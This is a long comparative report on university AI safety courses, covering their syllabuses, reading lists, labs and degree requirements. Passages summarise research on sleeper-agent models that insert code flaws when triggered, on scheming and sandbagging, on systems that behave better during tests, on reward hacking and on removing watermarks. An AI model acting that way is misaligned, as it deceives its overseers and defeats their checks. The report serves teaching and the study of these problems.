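| Tuesday | Alignment methods and evaluation | RLHF and training a model on written principles |
| Wednesday | Interpretability and monitoring | Activation patching in a language model |
| Thursday | Governance, economics and security | A policy exercise |

Activation patching suits a short lab because it turns a vague question into an experiment. A student gives a model two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "The Colosseum is in the city of", and records its internal activity each time. She then reruns the second prompt, replacing the activity at one place in the network with what she recorded there for the first. If the model now answers "Paris", that place carries information about which landmark the prompt named. If the answer stays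 "Rome", she tries somewhere else. The method can mislead because a model may have a second route to the same answer. Princeton's list includes a paper on one such illusion.

Barez taught scheming and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) on both Monday and Wednesday. The repetition makes sense because on Monday they illustrated how alignment can fail, and by Wednesday students had seen the evaluations that a sandbagging model would defeat. The case study was "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when the year was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. An evaluation that never mentioned 2024 would have missed it, but interpretability might be able to find it.

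However, the researchers put the flaw there on purpose. The experiment is strong evidence that safety training can leave a hidden behaviour in place, but it provides little evidence about how often such behaviour would arise by itself.

Only one programme had access to the labs, so most students who attended heard about these methods without trying them. That is a reasonable way to use a small number of teaching assistants, but Oxford's course was quite different without the labs, and a student's transcript or CV might not show which version they took.

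### Changing the model itself

A course at the Indian Institute of Technology Kharagpur goes further into the technical methods (IIT Kharagpur, 2026). The computer science department ran it in the spring semester, with three hours of classes a week. Several of the 17 syllabus entries are about ways to change a model after its original training, a subject that Barak and Henderson treat much more briefly. The course page describes AI safety as including "norms and policies", but no entry is about either.

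Task vectors are one example. A developer trains a copy of a model on toxic text, then subtracts the original weights from the new ones to get the task vector. If a weight rose from 0.40 to 0.46, its entry in the vector is 0.06, and subtracting that entry from the original weight gives 0.34. Doing this for every weight tends to produce a model that writes less toxic text and keeps most of its other skills, though the developer still has to test whether the subtraction has damaged something else.

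The syllabus also covers aligning a model as it generates text, when a developer adjusts the probability of each possible next word instead of changing the weights. This is easier to reverse than changing the weights, but anyone who has a copy of the model can leave the adjustment out. Students who know both methods can see why a safeguard that works for a model on a company's servers may not protect a downloadable one.

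One of the last topics is the "AI alignment paradox", the argument that the more clearly a model distinguishes good behaviour from bad, the easier it may be for someone to reverse the distinction. Emergent misalignment makes this more plausible because it suggests that a small amount of training can shift a model's behaviour across many subjects at once, and might also shift it back.

UC San Diego's *DSC 291 Safety in Generative AI (Fall 2025)* (2025) covers image generators as well as language models. In *Safety in Generative AI*, Wang (2025) divides the course into three parts: how generative AI works, its risks and how to reduce them, and watermarking. The risks range from plagiarism and deepfakes to existential threats.

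Watermarking hides a signal in a model's output that a detector can recognise later. In one common method, a secret key marks half of all words as "green" at each step, and the model chooses green words slightly more often than it otherwise would. Ordinary text of 200 words would contain about 100 green ones, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7. If a detector finds 130, the count is more than four standard deviations above chance, which is good evidence that the model wrote the text.

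The test is much less reliable on a single sentence, and someone can weaken the signal by rewording the text. It also can't identify text from models whose developers don't add a watermark. A third of the course's outline covers watermarking, which Yu-Xiang Wang researches, and students follow this one safeguard from the mathematics to the ways people defeat it.

### Breadth against depth

Barak wanted a broad course from the start. In *Call for suggestions*, he hoped to cover policy and draw lessons from software security, aviation, drug safety and nuclear arms control. He admitted that his aims were "somewhat conflicting". The course had 13 classes, so even a subject as large as interpretability got only one. Henderson's course at Princeton also spent one class on interpretability. He suggested 32 papers for that class, though students would usually debate two per session.

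A broad course helps students choose what to work on. Someone who has studied only interpretability may assume that every safety problem should be solved by looking inside the model, even when a simpler monitor or a legal duty would do more. Harvard students praised the range of topics, but some wanted more technical lectures and more time to question the guests. More technical lectures would also help students use that time well, because it is hard to challenge an expert on a subject you have only just encountered.

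Guest lecturers make the problem worse if each one starts from the beginning. Barak wrote in a comment under *Learnings from AI safety course so far* that he was trying to avoid "canned talks" and fit each lecture to what students had already seen, which was also why he didn't rely entirely on guests. This is harder because his students' backgrounds vary. Those who wrote the 2026 notes range from sophomores to students in a joint business degree, one of whom had worked as a machine-learning engineer.

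Much of the depth came from the final projects. According to Harvard's *CS 2881 AI Safety* (2025), one group studied subliminal learning, a newly discovered way for one model to pass a trait to another through seemingly unrelated data. For example, a model that likes owls can write lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those lists may come to like owls too. Developers often train models on other models' output and rely on filters to remove anything harmful, but filters can miss a trait passed on this way because the lists contain only numbers.

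Four students who spend a month on that question will learn how fragile such a result is and which details it depends on, but not much about tort law. Broad lectures and one narrow project seem a better compromise than 13 shallow weeks or a whole term on a single method, at least for students who haven't chosen a research topic. Kharagpur's syllabus is probably more useful for those who have.

### How quickly the material dates

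Barak's introduction includes a cautionary example about predicting AI progress. Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, had given AI a less than 8% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached it that summer, so a lecture that treated such mathematics as years away would have been out of date before the course began.

Readings go out of date faster in some subjects than in others. All nine papers that Henderson suggested for the 2025 class on attacks and misuse are from 2023 or 2024. For the next week's class, on how to specify rewards, seven of the 18 are from before 2022, and the oldest is from 2016. Developers fix particular weaknesses and attackers find new ones, so a paper on one attack may soon have only historical interest. Stating what people want remains difficult even as companies release new models, so older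 papers on that problem stay relevant. Henderson's law readings also stay relevant, and some predate ChatGPT by several years.

An instructor can limit the damage by choosing examples for the method they illustrate. Students can apply the formula for a standard error to any model, and the comparison between independent and shared weaknesses to future safeguards. But a course that taught only durable ideas would appeal much less to people who want to know what companies do now.

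Course plans can change even within a single term. Harvard University's schedule for November 2025 lists only regulation, standards and audits under the class called "Emotional Reliance and Persuasion." Barak probably changed the topic without updating the description. The same page still listed several experiments and readings later in that term as "to be determined."

Constant revision also takes work. The head teaching assistant spent a great deal of time on Harvard's first edition and expected later ones to need less, because the structure would already exist. That seems right for the projects and weekly experiments, which can keep the same form each year, but not for the lectures. By the sixth week of the second edition, Barak had already added two new session titles and reordered most of the others.

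## Introductory and broad safety courses

Some of Barak's Harvard students had retrained a model before the first class, but an introductory course has to work for people who will never train one. Some of these people will help decide whether a hospital or a benefits office should rely on an AI system, and they will need to know what to ask about it.

Instructors of broad courses assume that much the same questions apply to harms happening now and harms that may be decades away. Max Lamparth, who created Stanford's CS 120, has done research that supports this. In a *Fellowship Spotlight* interview with Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), he describes testing ten language models on 16 questionnaires about conditions such as psychosis, mania and suicidal thoughts. Most of the models could have harmed someone who turned to them in an emergency, and two attempts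 to make them safer had disappointing results. In another study, language models played the leaders of countries in conflict. They tended to start arms races, and some used nuclear weapons first.

Lamparth explains both cases by saying that training can make a model favour a behaviour but can't guarantee it. Someone who has learned to ask how often a therapy chatbot misses a suicidal user, and how anyone found out, can ask the same questions about a system meant to automate part of a military decision.

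### How CS 120 proceeds

*Introduction to AI Safety* has roots in Stanford's teaching about human extinction. An earlier class on that subject led to a study track on catastrophic risks and to the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), according to The Stanford Daily's *THINK 65 examines paths to human extinction*. SERI's *Courses* lists Lamparth's class among those its staff teach and describes basic knowledge of machine learning as helpful but not required.

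The computer science department and the Science, Technology and Society department both listed the class. Lamparth credits this joint listing with attracting a broad audience and a range of opinions. For their final project, students can run experiments, review research or recommend policies.

The course covers both faults in particular models and systemic problems. A chatbot that misreads a suicidal message is faulty. The problem becomes systemic if every clinic in a city buys that chatbot, because they will all miss the same patients, even if each clinic made a reasonable choice.

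Stanford's autumn 2024 course scheduled reward functions and human preferences first, then the effect of data (Stanford, 2024). An average score can hide how data affects a minority of users. Suppose 95% of a chatbot's test users write in English and 5% in Spanish, and it recognises 96% of emergencies in English but only 60% in Spanish. Its overall score is still 0.95 × 96% + 0.05 × 60%, or about 94%.

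The course next covered robustness, meaning whether a system still works when someone tries to break it. Later in the term, Sydney Katz, a guest from Stanford, lectured on validation, which estimates how often a system will fail in the conditions it is likely to meet. This is difficult because good systems rarely fail. Suppose aircraft come dangerously close on one flight in 10,000, and a collision-avoidance program fails in one of every 1,000 such encounters. An engineer who simulated ordinary flights would need ten million of them, on average, to see one failure. If she simulated only the dangerous encounters, she would need 1,000, and could then divide the failure rate by 10,000 to get the rate per flight.

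This shortcut depends on knowing how often dangerous encounters occur. Radar records can supply that figure for aircraft, but nobody has a similar record of every kind of conversation that could go badly wrong. A student can learn the method from aviation but has to be careful about using it on a chatbot.

Lamparth gave interpretability two lectures, one for people with full access to a model and one for people who can only see its inputs and outputs. Outside research, the developer of a program that rejects loan applications can study its internal computations, while a rejected applicant might only be able to change the postcode on the form and see whether the decision changes.

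A lecture on the "troubles" of anthropomorphising AI followed. If a shop's chatbot promises a refund that the shop doesn't offer, it may be more useful to look at the chatbot's instructions or the text it learned from than to assume it lied and look for a motive. The next week, Lamparth asked what intelligence is and whether it wants anything. This is a good order because students hear why "wants" can mislead before they consider whether the word might sometimes be right.

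The last lecture, on scalable oversight, returned to human preferences, this time for tasks where people can't easily judge the answers. In a 2026 interview with the Hoover Institution, where he is now a research fellow, Lamparth said that AI is most useful where people can check the answer. On other tasks, he said, it has to learn what counts as a good answer from human judgement, a signal that is "both hard to pin down and easy to game".

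### What changed in 2025

The schedule from Stanford (2025) has the same core but less philosophy and more outside speakers.

| Subject | Autumn 2024 | Autumn 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Human preferences | Two lectures and a guest on aligning language models | Two lectures |
| Conflicting values | Guest on multivalue alignment and ethics | Guest on social choice for engineers |
| Attacks on models | One lecture | One lecture, also covering systems of several AIs, and a guest |
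| Validation | Guest, in week 6 | Guest, in week 3 |
| Formal methods | None | Part of one class |
| Interpretability | Two lectures | One lecture |
| Anthropomorphism | One lecture | None |
| Intelligence and wanting | One lecture | One lecture, with optional attendance |
| Mental health | None | Guests from OpenAI |
| Governance | Guest on technical governance | Part of one class |
| Scalable oversight | Last class | Week 9 |

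One of the mental health speakers, Declan Grabb, had worked with Lamparth on language models in mental healthcare. The new session suits a broad course because it covers harm that students may have seen among their friends, and because it is hard to say how a chatbot should respond. A chatbot that sends every sad user to a crisis line would rarely miss an emergency but would be useless to most people.

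Where formal methods apply, they give a stronger guarantee than testing. Suppose a controller sets a steering value of 0.5x + 0.2y, where x always lies between −1 and 1 and y between −2 and 2. Its magnitude can't exceed 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9, so it never reaches a limit of 1. This proof covers every possible input, which no number of tests could do. But someone first has to write the requirement as mathematics, and nobody knows how to do that for "don't make a depressed person worse".

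Dropping the lecture on anthropomorphism seems a pity for this audience. People with no technical background are probably the most likely to believe a chatbot's account of its feelings, and companionship is now one of the risks Lamparth worries about. In the Hoover interview, he describes systems that drift "from tool to companion" and encourage people to rely on them too much. He may have covered the subject in other classes, such as the one on safe interaction between people and AI.

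Stanford names Z. Robertson as the class's instructor for autumn 2026 in *Social Dynamics of Data and Information (SDDI)*, a list of courses for one branch of the STS major. The class is still worth three units and meets twice a week. Robertson may have changed the topics from the 2025 schedule.

### Who writes about existential risk

In both years, the CS 120 staff told students that white men living in rich countries had written much of the recent work on existential risk, especially on longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a moral priority. The staff said they had deliberately chosen work by a broader range of scholars, and asked students to consider how an author's social, economic and political position affects their views.

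An argument isn't wrong because of who makes it. A proof that a proxy reward is hackable, for example, holds whatever its author's background. But many claims about existential risk depend on judgements, such as how likely a catastrophe is or how much weight to give people who don't exist yet. If ten people with similar lives and friends agree on a probability, their agreement is weaker evidence than if ten people had reached it separately. Such a group might also overlook some risks. People who have never depended on welfare, for instance, may not think of an AI that wrongly stops someone's payments.

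Lamparth pursued a related point in *Introduction to AI Governance*, which he taught with Anka Reuel at Stanford in winter 2025. One week covered evidence that AI systems fit Western norms too closely, and ways to correct this with surveys and data from other countries. The final class covered arguments for and against the claim that AI threatens human existence. A broad course that criticises who writes this literature should also teach its arguments, or students will learn only that they are supposed to distrust it.

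### Robots and aircraft

The Stanford Center for AI Safety takes a broader view of the subject than Lamparth does. Katz teaches a course on validating safety-critical systems, and Stanford University lists it alongside a course on decision making under uncertainty, two on robot autonomy, one on safe and interactive robotics, and Nina Vasan's *AI's Psyche and Psych*.

Engineers have good reason to count robotics as part of AI safety, because a delivery robot that misjudges its distance from a child can do serious harm even if it has the right goal. The graduate seminar *Embodied Artificial Intelligence Safety, Spring 2026* (2026) teaches students to use control theory to compute safe decisions, and machine learning to estimate uncertainty and detect situations unlike any in the training data. A robot needs both, because calculating a safe distance doesn't help if the robot mistakes a child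 for a shadow.

The robotics courses are less useful for work on language models, whose failures are harder to define than a collision. A student who took only these courses would be well prepared to make a car safe but might never study how a reward is learned from human ratings.

### A philosophy department's version

Queens College, City University of New York, offered "Philosophy and The Challenge of the Future" in autumn 2023. Its instructor explained the design in *I designed an AI safety course (for a philosophy department)* (2023). The instructor expected students to know nothing about how AI works and thought they might have little background in philosophy. Their majors ranged from computer science to psychology. The instructor planned to combine philosophy, AI safety, and science and technology studies, partly to avoid copying the AI Safety Fundamentals curriculum.

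The class spent three weeks on what AI is, four on its significance for humanity, and then two on the basics of AI safety. The safety readings covered how machines might learn values and two claims about advanced AI. According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, so high intelligence does not guarantee good goals. The other claim extends Russell's point about fetching the coffee. It holds that systems with very different goals would have reason to do some of the same things, such as get more computing power as well as stay switched on.

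Philosophy students are well placed to question these claims. For instance, the orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, and doesn't imply that developers are likely to build a highly intelligent system with a terrible goal. The later weeks covered whether an intelligence explosion could happen, whether a language model could be conscious, and what people owe to future generations. Technical alignment had one week near the end, and the only reading was *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

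The STS material was thinner. It included Sheila Jasanoff on risk and responsibility, and a reading that applies the theory of "normal accidents" to AI. According to that theory, small faults in a complicated system can combine in ways nobody planned for. For example, a hospital might use one program to rank patients by urgency and another to book appointments. If the ranking program treats a late appointment as a sign that a case isn't urgent, a single booking error could keep pushing a sick patient further back, even though both programs work as designed.

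The reading list included work by Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*, in four of the 15 weeks. It also included work by Toby Ord, William MacAskill and Eliezer Yudkowsky. These readings resemble the literature that the CS 120 staff wanted to balance. One reader suggested adding David Thorstad's "Against the singularity hypothesis", which would have given students a critical view alongside the authors who take an intelligence explosion seriously.

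### A casebook for law schools

Kevin Frazier's open casebook is a template for a 16-week class on AI risk, mainly for law students. Other instructors can copy it, shorten it and publish their own versions, so it indicates what some legal scholars want to teach but not how many do. In Open Casebook's *A template syllabus*, Frazier compares its intended students to emergency planners, who have to act calmly before they know everything.

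Frazier argues that people adopt each new technology faster than the last, which leaves less time to write rules for it. By his figures, it took nearly 70 years for more than 30% of Americans to own a telephone, 25 years for television to reach that share, and under ten for mobile phones. ChatGPT had more than 100 million users within two months. The trend is real enough, but the ChatGPT comparison exaggerates it. Frazier counts from the telephone's invention but from ChatGPT's launch, even though ChatGPT built on decades of earlier research. Its 100 million users were also only a little over 1% of the world's population, and trying a free website is easier than buying a telephone.

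The best part of the template is a set of exercises in which students turn a general fear into a legal question. They choose a threat, identify what makes it more or less likely, and work out who could change those factors, how, and with what legal power. For example, if the threat is that criminals steal a powerful model, one factor is how well its developer guards its servers. A legislature could require regular security audits, so the student has to find out whether a state may impose them on a company based elsewhere, and how to persuade the legislators to try.

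For the main project, students write to a specific official who could act on their proposal. This is useful because it pushes them to propose something more concrete than "governments should regulate AI". But Frazier requires no previous knowledge of AI, and a good legal argument can rest on a technical mistake. For example, a student might propose that every model carry a watermark without realising that someone who downloads an open model can remove it.

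### An undergraduate course called "AI Alignment"

UC Santa Barbara offered undergraduates a course with a narrower title, *AI Alignment*, in winter 2026. Galen Pogoncheff taught it in the College of Creative Studies, and the class met twice a week for 75 minutes. He also teaches a computer science projects course there, according to the college's page *Galen Pogoncheff*.

The catalogue entry lists no topics, and the title is poor evidence of what students learned because other instructors use the word "alignment" in such different ways. Still, the course shows that a department can offer alignment by name within an undergraduate major, without presenting it as part of ethics or general safety.

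### Does any degree require it?

CS 120 is optional at Stanford. All undergraduate engineers there have to take one course on technology and society, and Stanford's *Technology in Society Courses 2026-27* (2026) lists more than 30 options for most of them, including CS 120 and "Engineering the Roman Empire." Civil engineering students have to take a course on legal and ethical principles in construction instead.

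The requirements in Stanford's *Major* give computer science students a reason to choose a course other than CS 120. *Equity and Governance for Artificial Intelligence* satisfies both the technology-and-society requirement and a writing requirement, while CS 120 satisfies only the former. The department also lists CS 120 among its optional humanities electives but not its general computer science electives, which include *Algorithmic Fairness* and *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. The STS major also classifies it as a "socio-cultural" course. These classifications are odd for a class built mainly on technical research papers, and they may suggest to students that safety is something to think about after building an AI system.

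The best evidence for the United States as a whole comes from *Mapping AI Programs in the U.S* (Muzny, Ithier and colleagues, 2026), by Felix Muzny's group at Northeastern University. The group searched the websites of 569 institutions, which together produced 86% of American computer science graduates in 2023. By April 2026 it had found 73 AI majors, up from 62 at the end of January, and 89 AI minors. It could analyse the requirements of 66 majors and 87 minors.

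| Required course | AI majors | AI minors |
|---|---|---|
| General AI | 92% | 78.2% |
| AI ethics or responsible AI | 37.9% | 24.1% |
| AI safety or alignment | No separate category | No separate category |

About 25 of the 66 majors require a course in AI ethics, as do 21 of the 87 minors. Muzny and colleagues sorted AI courses into 13 types, including robotics, computer vision and "miscellaneous", but none of the types was safety. A required safety course could have been counted under ethics or miscellaneous, so their results don't show whether any degree requires one.

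They also mapped only programmes in computing departments, which excludes some of the most likely places to find these courses. Cal Poly Pomona's *AI Ethics and Society Option* (2026) requires a philosophy course on the ethics of AI, as well as courses on the history of AI and Python for beginners. Other students learn about AI safety within a course on another subject, which a count of course titles would miss. For example, Stanford's course on online abuse includes *AI Safety Part I* (Stamos, 2026), which teaches how companies build safeguards into models.

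The average AI major specifies about 18 credits of AI, or roughly six courses, which leaves room for a required safety course. Adding one to a minor is harder. Of the 87 minors, 59 require only one specific course of every student, so a department would have to add a requirement or replace the general introduction to AI. A required ethics course might already cover some safety, though studies of ethics syllabuses are a better guide to that than the course's title.

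### Does breadth hide misalignment?

Someone who worries mainly about misalignment could object that the habits these courses teach fail when they matter most, with deceptive systems. Careful tests should find bias in a loan program, because the program doesn't behave better when an auditor is testing it. A deceptive system might behave better during tests, and more tests of the same kind would then make people more confident in it.

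Narrower courses spend more time on misalignment. Grosse's Toronto class centred on the motivations of future AI systems (*About This Course*), and Stanford's course on superintelligence covers little else. MAIA, the student group at MIT, spends one week on outer alignment (whether the stated objective is right) and another on inner alignment (whether the system has learned that objective). In CS 120, by contrast, no lecture title mentions inner alignment or deception, and in 2025 students could skip the class on what an intelligent system might want. A student could finish the course thinking of misalignment as just another defect, like a gap in the data.

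People who test ordinary products have also faced this problem. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised laboratory tests and cut emissions only during them, and researchers found the difference by measuring emissions on the road. A student who knows that story will ask whether an AI system behaves the same way when nobody seems to be checking. The comparison is limited because Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose and investigators could question them, whereas a model might learn to recognise tests without anyone knowing.

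Present harms can also lead students to the specific problem. Lamparth argues that flattery and overconfidence result from how companies train their models. A chatbot that tells a depressed man what he wants to hear pleases him without helping him, and an AI research assistant that hides a failed experiment would do much the same to a scientist. The consequences could be far worse with a more powerful system, but a student who understands the chatbot already understands much of the mechanism.

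The objection does show that a broad course needs at least one class on systems that behave differently when they are being tested. Such a course would be enough for a future hospital manager, but a future alignment researcher needs a second one. The Queens College instructor planned for these students by recommending AI Safety Fundamentals towards the end of the term.

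## What the reading lists share and where they differ

If alignment is one subject, these courses should assign much of the same reading. Four public reading lists include enough titles to check whether they do.

The longest reading list is from Peter Henderson's spring 2025 seminar at Princeton University, which suggested 123 works, not counting five repeats. Daniel Brown's autumn 2023 course at the University of Utah has 49 (*Course Syllabus*, 2023). The count for Boaz Barak's autumn 2025 course at Harvard University covers 35 entries from three of its 13 sessions, on training language models, recursive self-improvement and scheming. Stanford University names four papers for its undated superintelligence course and calls them "some of the articles we will draw from". Together the lists contain 200 different works. Scott Niekum's course at UMass Amherst and Aaron Roth's at Penn are included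 only in the comparison of topics.

The length of a reading list is a poor guide to how much students have to read. Henderson requires none of his 123 works. With two debates a week for ten weeks and one paper per debate, his class would discuss 20 of them, and each student needs to write responses to only four. Barak asked students to read nine of the 35 Harvard entries before class. Niekum's course at UMass Amherst requires every reading on its list, usually two for each of 23 classes. Students there can skip three critiques, so each writes about 43 in a term. Henderson's course may well require less reading than Niekum's, even though its list is the longest.

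### Four works that recur

No work appears on all four lists. Three works appear on three lists: a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues on learning from human comparisons, the 2022 InstructGPT paper by Long Ouyang and colleagues, and the 2016 paper by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues that introduced cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). A paper on goal misgeneralisation by Lauro Langosco and colleagues is on two lists and probably a third. The table shows which heading each course lists them under.

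| Work | Harvard | Princeton | Stanford | Utah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2017 | Modern LLM training | Reward specification and learning | Not listed | RL from human preferences |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Modern LLM training (read in advance) | Human reward design | Not listed | RL from human preferences |
| CIRL, 2016 | Not listed | Reward specification and learning | Listed without a session | Optimal teaching |
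| Langosco, 2021 | Scheming, reward hacking and deception | Goal misgeneralisation | Not listed | Reward specification issues (probably) |

Christiano's paper "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" showed that a program could learn a task without a hand-written formula for scoring it. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, which are hard to score with a formula, from about 900 human choices between short video clips of its movements. Instructors assign the paper because it presents the whole method in a form that students can follow and reproduce.

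InstructGPT applied the method to a language model that people could talk to. Human raters preferred answers from its 1.3-billion-parameter model to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. This result gives students clear early evidence that training on preferences can matter more to users than a model's size.

CIRL gives an exact definition of a machine that is trying to help someone whose wishes it doesn't know. Many discussions of alignment define the problem less precisely, so CIRL suits an instructor who wants students to prove things.

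The paper on goal misgeneralisation gives classes a real example of a system that learned the wrong goal from a correct reward. Langosco and colleagues trained a program on a video game in which a coin was always at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the end of the level.

The University of Utah schedule gives only the title "Goal Misgeneralization", which could mean either Langosco's paper or a 2022 paper by Rohin Shah and colleagues at DeepMind. Henderson's Princeton course lists both, so it shares a reading with Utah either way. Harvard lists only Langosco's paper. Princeton dates that paper to 2021 and Harvard to 2022, probably because one used the preprint's date and the other the conference's.

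Under these headings, courses can use the same paper for quite different purposes. At Harvard, students read InstructGPT alongside technical reports from the Chinese company DeepSeek to learn how companies build a model. At Princeton, it was an example of how to design a reward. CIRL was taught as a theory of teaching at Utah and as a proposal for controlling superintelligence at Stanford.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* criticises "preferentism", and the same criticism can be made of all four works. The first three model what people want as a reward function. According to the essay, researchers usually describe goal misgeneralisation as a mismatch between the function a system learned and the one people intended. A student who read only the shared works could conclude that alignment means making two functions match.

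Princeton's list does the most to counter that conclusion. It includes a survey of RLHF's limits and a paper by Micah Carroll and colleagues on preferences that change and that an AI can influence.

### Different readings for the same idea

Beyond those four, only three works certainly appear on two lists. Harvard and Princeton both list *Constitutional AI*, in which a model revises its answers according to written principles. Princeton and Utah share DeepMind's research plan on reward modelling, and Harvard and Utah share *Inverse Reward Design*. At least 192 of the 200 works appear on only one list. Of the nine works that Barak's students read in advance, Utah lists one (InstructGPT) and Princeton lists two.

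This makes the courses look less alike than they are. Harvard's count leaves out its sessions on security and interpretability, where it would be most likely to overlap with Princeton. And instructors often teach the same idea from different texts. Reward hacking is the best example:

- Stanford lists the formal definition by Skalse and colleagues.
- Harvard lists a long blog post by Lilian Weng, who was formerly at OpenAI.
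- Princeton suggests a DeepMind post, whose examples include a simulated robot that flipped a block over when it should have stacked it, and an experimental paper by Alexander Pan and colleagues.

Students from these courses could discuss reward hacking with one another even if they had read none of the same papers. The Stanford student could prove that a proxy is hackable, while the Harvard student would probably have seen a wider range of cases.

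Princeton and Harvard also list different papers on systems that change the people they serve. Princeton has Carroll's paper, while Harvard has an earlier one by David Krueger and colleagues on hidden incentives for a program to shift its own data. A recommender might do this by driving away users whose tastes are hard to predict. The readings on scalable oversight differ too. Stanford lists *AI Safety via Debate*, but Princeton does not, even though Henderson gave scalable oversight a whole session. His suggestions included breaking a hard question into easier ones and using a weak model to supervise a stronger one.

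Titles alone are therefore a poor test of what the courses share. Judged by topic, the UMass Amherst and Penn courses also fit the common core. Niekum spends five of his 23 classes on learning from human or AI feedback and the models of preference behind it, and one on cooperation and corrigibility. Roth's course opens with Christiano's paper and InstructGPT, and later covers CIRL. The courses share a small set of problems about getting an objective from people and what happens when it is wrong, but they don't yet have a common set of readings.

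### What kinds of sources, and how old

The lists differ more in where their readings come from. In the next table, a paper counts as peer-reviewed if it has appeared in a refereed journal or conference, even if the instructor linked to an earlier version. DeepSeek's R1 paper counts, for example, although it was still a company report when Barak's class discussed it, six days before it came out in *Nature*. Some works could go in more than one row, so the shares may be off by about five percentage points. Stanford's list is too short for percentages. Three of its four papers are peer-reviewed, and the fourth, on debate, is an OpenAI preprint.

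| Kind of source | Harvard (35) | Princeton (123) | Utah (49) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed computing or engineering paper | 29% | 49% | 84% |
| Preprint or research institute's report | 29% | 18% | 6% |
| Company report or post | 17% | 18% | 4% |
| Forum post, essay, blog or talk | 23% | 4% | 0% |
| Law or social science | 3% | 11% | 2% |
| Textbook | 0% | 0% | 4% |

Utah's figure is high because of its subject. Robotics researchers have worked on imitation and shared control for decades and mostly publish at conferences. Harvard's figure is low largely because of the session on recursive self-improvement, which few journals cover and people mostly discuss in institute reports and blog posts. In the training session, most of the important papers are by companies because they trained the models.

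The third row understates companies' role, because Christiano's paper, from OpenAI and DeepMind, and InstructGPT, from OpenAI, both count as peer-reviewed.

Peer review is also a weak guide to quality here. A conference reviewer may spend only a few hours on a paper, while researchers have tested some company reports for years. More practically, a referee can ask for a missing experiment before publication, but readers of a blog post have to notice the omission themselves.

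The ages differ just as much:

| First appeared | Harvard | Princeton | Utah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2020 | 14% | 10% | 61% |
| 2020–2022 | 20% | 21% | 37% |
| 2023 or later | 66% | 69% | 2% |

Brown taught in 2023, so he could have assigned little from the last row. It is fairer to compare how old the works were when each course ran. More than half of the works on Utah's list were at least five years old, compared with a fifth of Harvard's and about an eighth of Princeton's. Utah's oldest, the paper on the driving network ALVINN, dates from the late 1980s.

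The Princeton and Harvard lists will probably date faster, but the older papers at Utah don't explain how anyone trains a chatbot.

These shares describe what instructors can assign, which isn't quite what they teach. For example, a list of the papers in Roger Grosse's Toronto course would leave out the lectures on scattered online material that he announced in *About This Course*, making the course look more conventional than it was.

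### What only one course assigns

Among the works counted, only Princeton's include any law. Besides the tort readings, Henderson suggested Lina Khan's *Amazon's Antitrust Paradox*, which argues that courts miss the harm a dominant platform can do if they look mainly at short-term prices. An article by Ganesh Sitaraman and Tejas Narechania applies anti-monopoly ideas to AI. If one company sold most of the chips, rented out most of the computers and also trained models, it could favour its own models even when each of them was perfectly aligned. Nothing on the other lists would help a student see this problem.

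Princeton's list also devotes an unusually large share to a single technical subject, with interpretability papers making up 26% of it. Law and social science readings together make up 11%, although the course spent two full weeks and part of a third on them.

Thirteen of Harvard's 35 entries are about whether AI will speed up its own development, and none is on another list. They include growth economics as well as the paper on AlphaZero, which learned chess and shogi by playing against itself. Harvard is also alone in covering how companies train models to reason. *DeepSeekMath*, which students read in advance, describes a method that compares several answers to the same question. Each answer's score is

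(r − mean) / standard deviation,

where r is its reward and the other two figures come from the whole group. If two of four answers are right and earn 1 each, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so right answers score +1 and wrong ones −1. If only one is right, it scores about +1.7 and the others −0.6. Training therefore pushes hardest towards successes that are rare for that question. It would also push hard towards a rare trick that fooled the grader, which is a good reason for a safety class to study the formula.

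At Utah, eight readings cover shared control of robots and interfaces that adapt to their users. In one such system, a person steers a robot arm with a joystick while a program guesses which cup they are reaching for and helps more as its confidence in the guess rises. This is alignment with a particular person over a few seconds. The program has to infer a goal from behaviour, as CIRL's robot does, though many researchers who work on language models would not think of it as part of their field.

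Harsanyi's 1955 work on combining people's welfare, which Roth assigns at Penn, is on none of the four lists. Princeton's session on values comes closest, with papers on pluralistic alignment and on whose feedback developers collect, but these are mostly about measuring how people differ, while Harsanyi's theorem is about how a group may act on those differences.

Barak's opening session included two contrasting readings on the future of AI and its risks, according to the student notes in *CS 2881r AI safety week 1 introduction*. One, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, describes AI as a "normal" technology that will take decades to change society. Harvard's count leaves these readings out, and a count of topics would miss their disagreement anyway. They matter because many of the other works assume that advanced AI is a special danger, and a student may not notice an assumption that everyone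 on a list makes.

### Do ethics courses assign the same works?

Universities taught courses on fairness and ethics in computing before most of these safety courses existed. If the two kinds of course assign the same readings, a required ethics class could already be giving students part of a safety education. Researchers have begun to study ethics syllabuses systematically, though with small samples.

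*A Justice Lens on Fairness and Ethics Courses in Computing Education* (Andrews, Kanubala and colleagues, 2025) examines 24 syllabuses from 16 American institutions. Eighteen were for graduate courses, and 16 came from computer science departments. The researchers wrote a rubric with 20 criteria, including the variety of assignments and whether a course names the harms that technology can do. They had a small OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, score each syllabus from 0 to 3 on each criterion. The model scored each syllabus four times, once each in the role of an instructor, a department chair, an internal evaluator and an external evaluator.

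The simulated chairs gave lower marks than the simulated instructors, especially for accessible materials. Graduate courses scored higher than undergraduate ones on most criteria. Few syllabuses discussed justice explicitly, although ethics, fairness and social impact were common themes.

Agreement between these evaluators proves little, because all four were the same model with different instructions. Their differences reflect how the model portrays a department chair, and real chairs may behave differently. The model also counted unreliably and at one point invented syllabuses that weren't in the sample. Andrews and colleagues checked its counts by hand, but some figures are still inconsistent. They say that 64% of the courses are entirely about AI, but no whole number of courses out of 24 gives that percentage. For ethics, they give two of the six undergraduate courses in one sentence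 and 50% soon afterwards.

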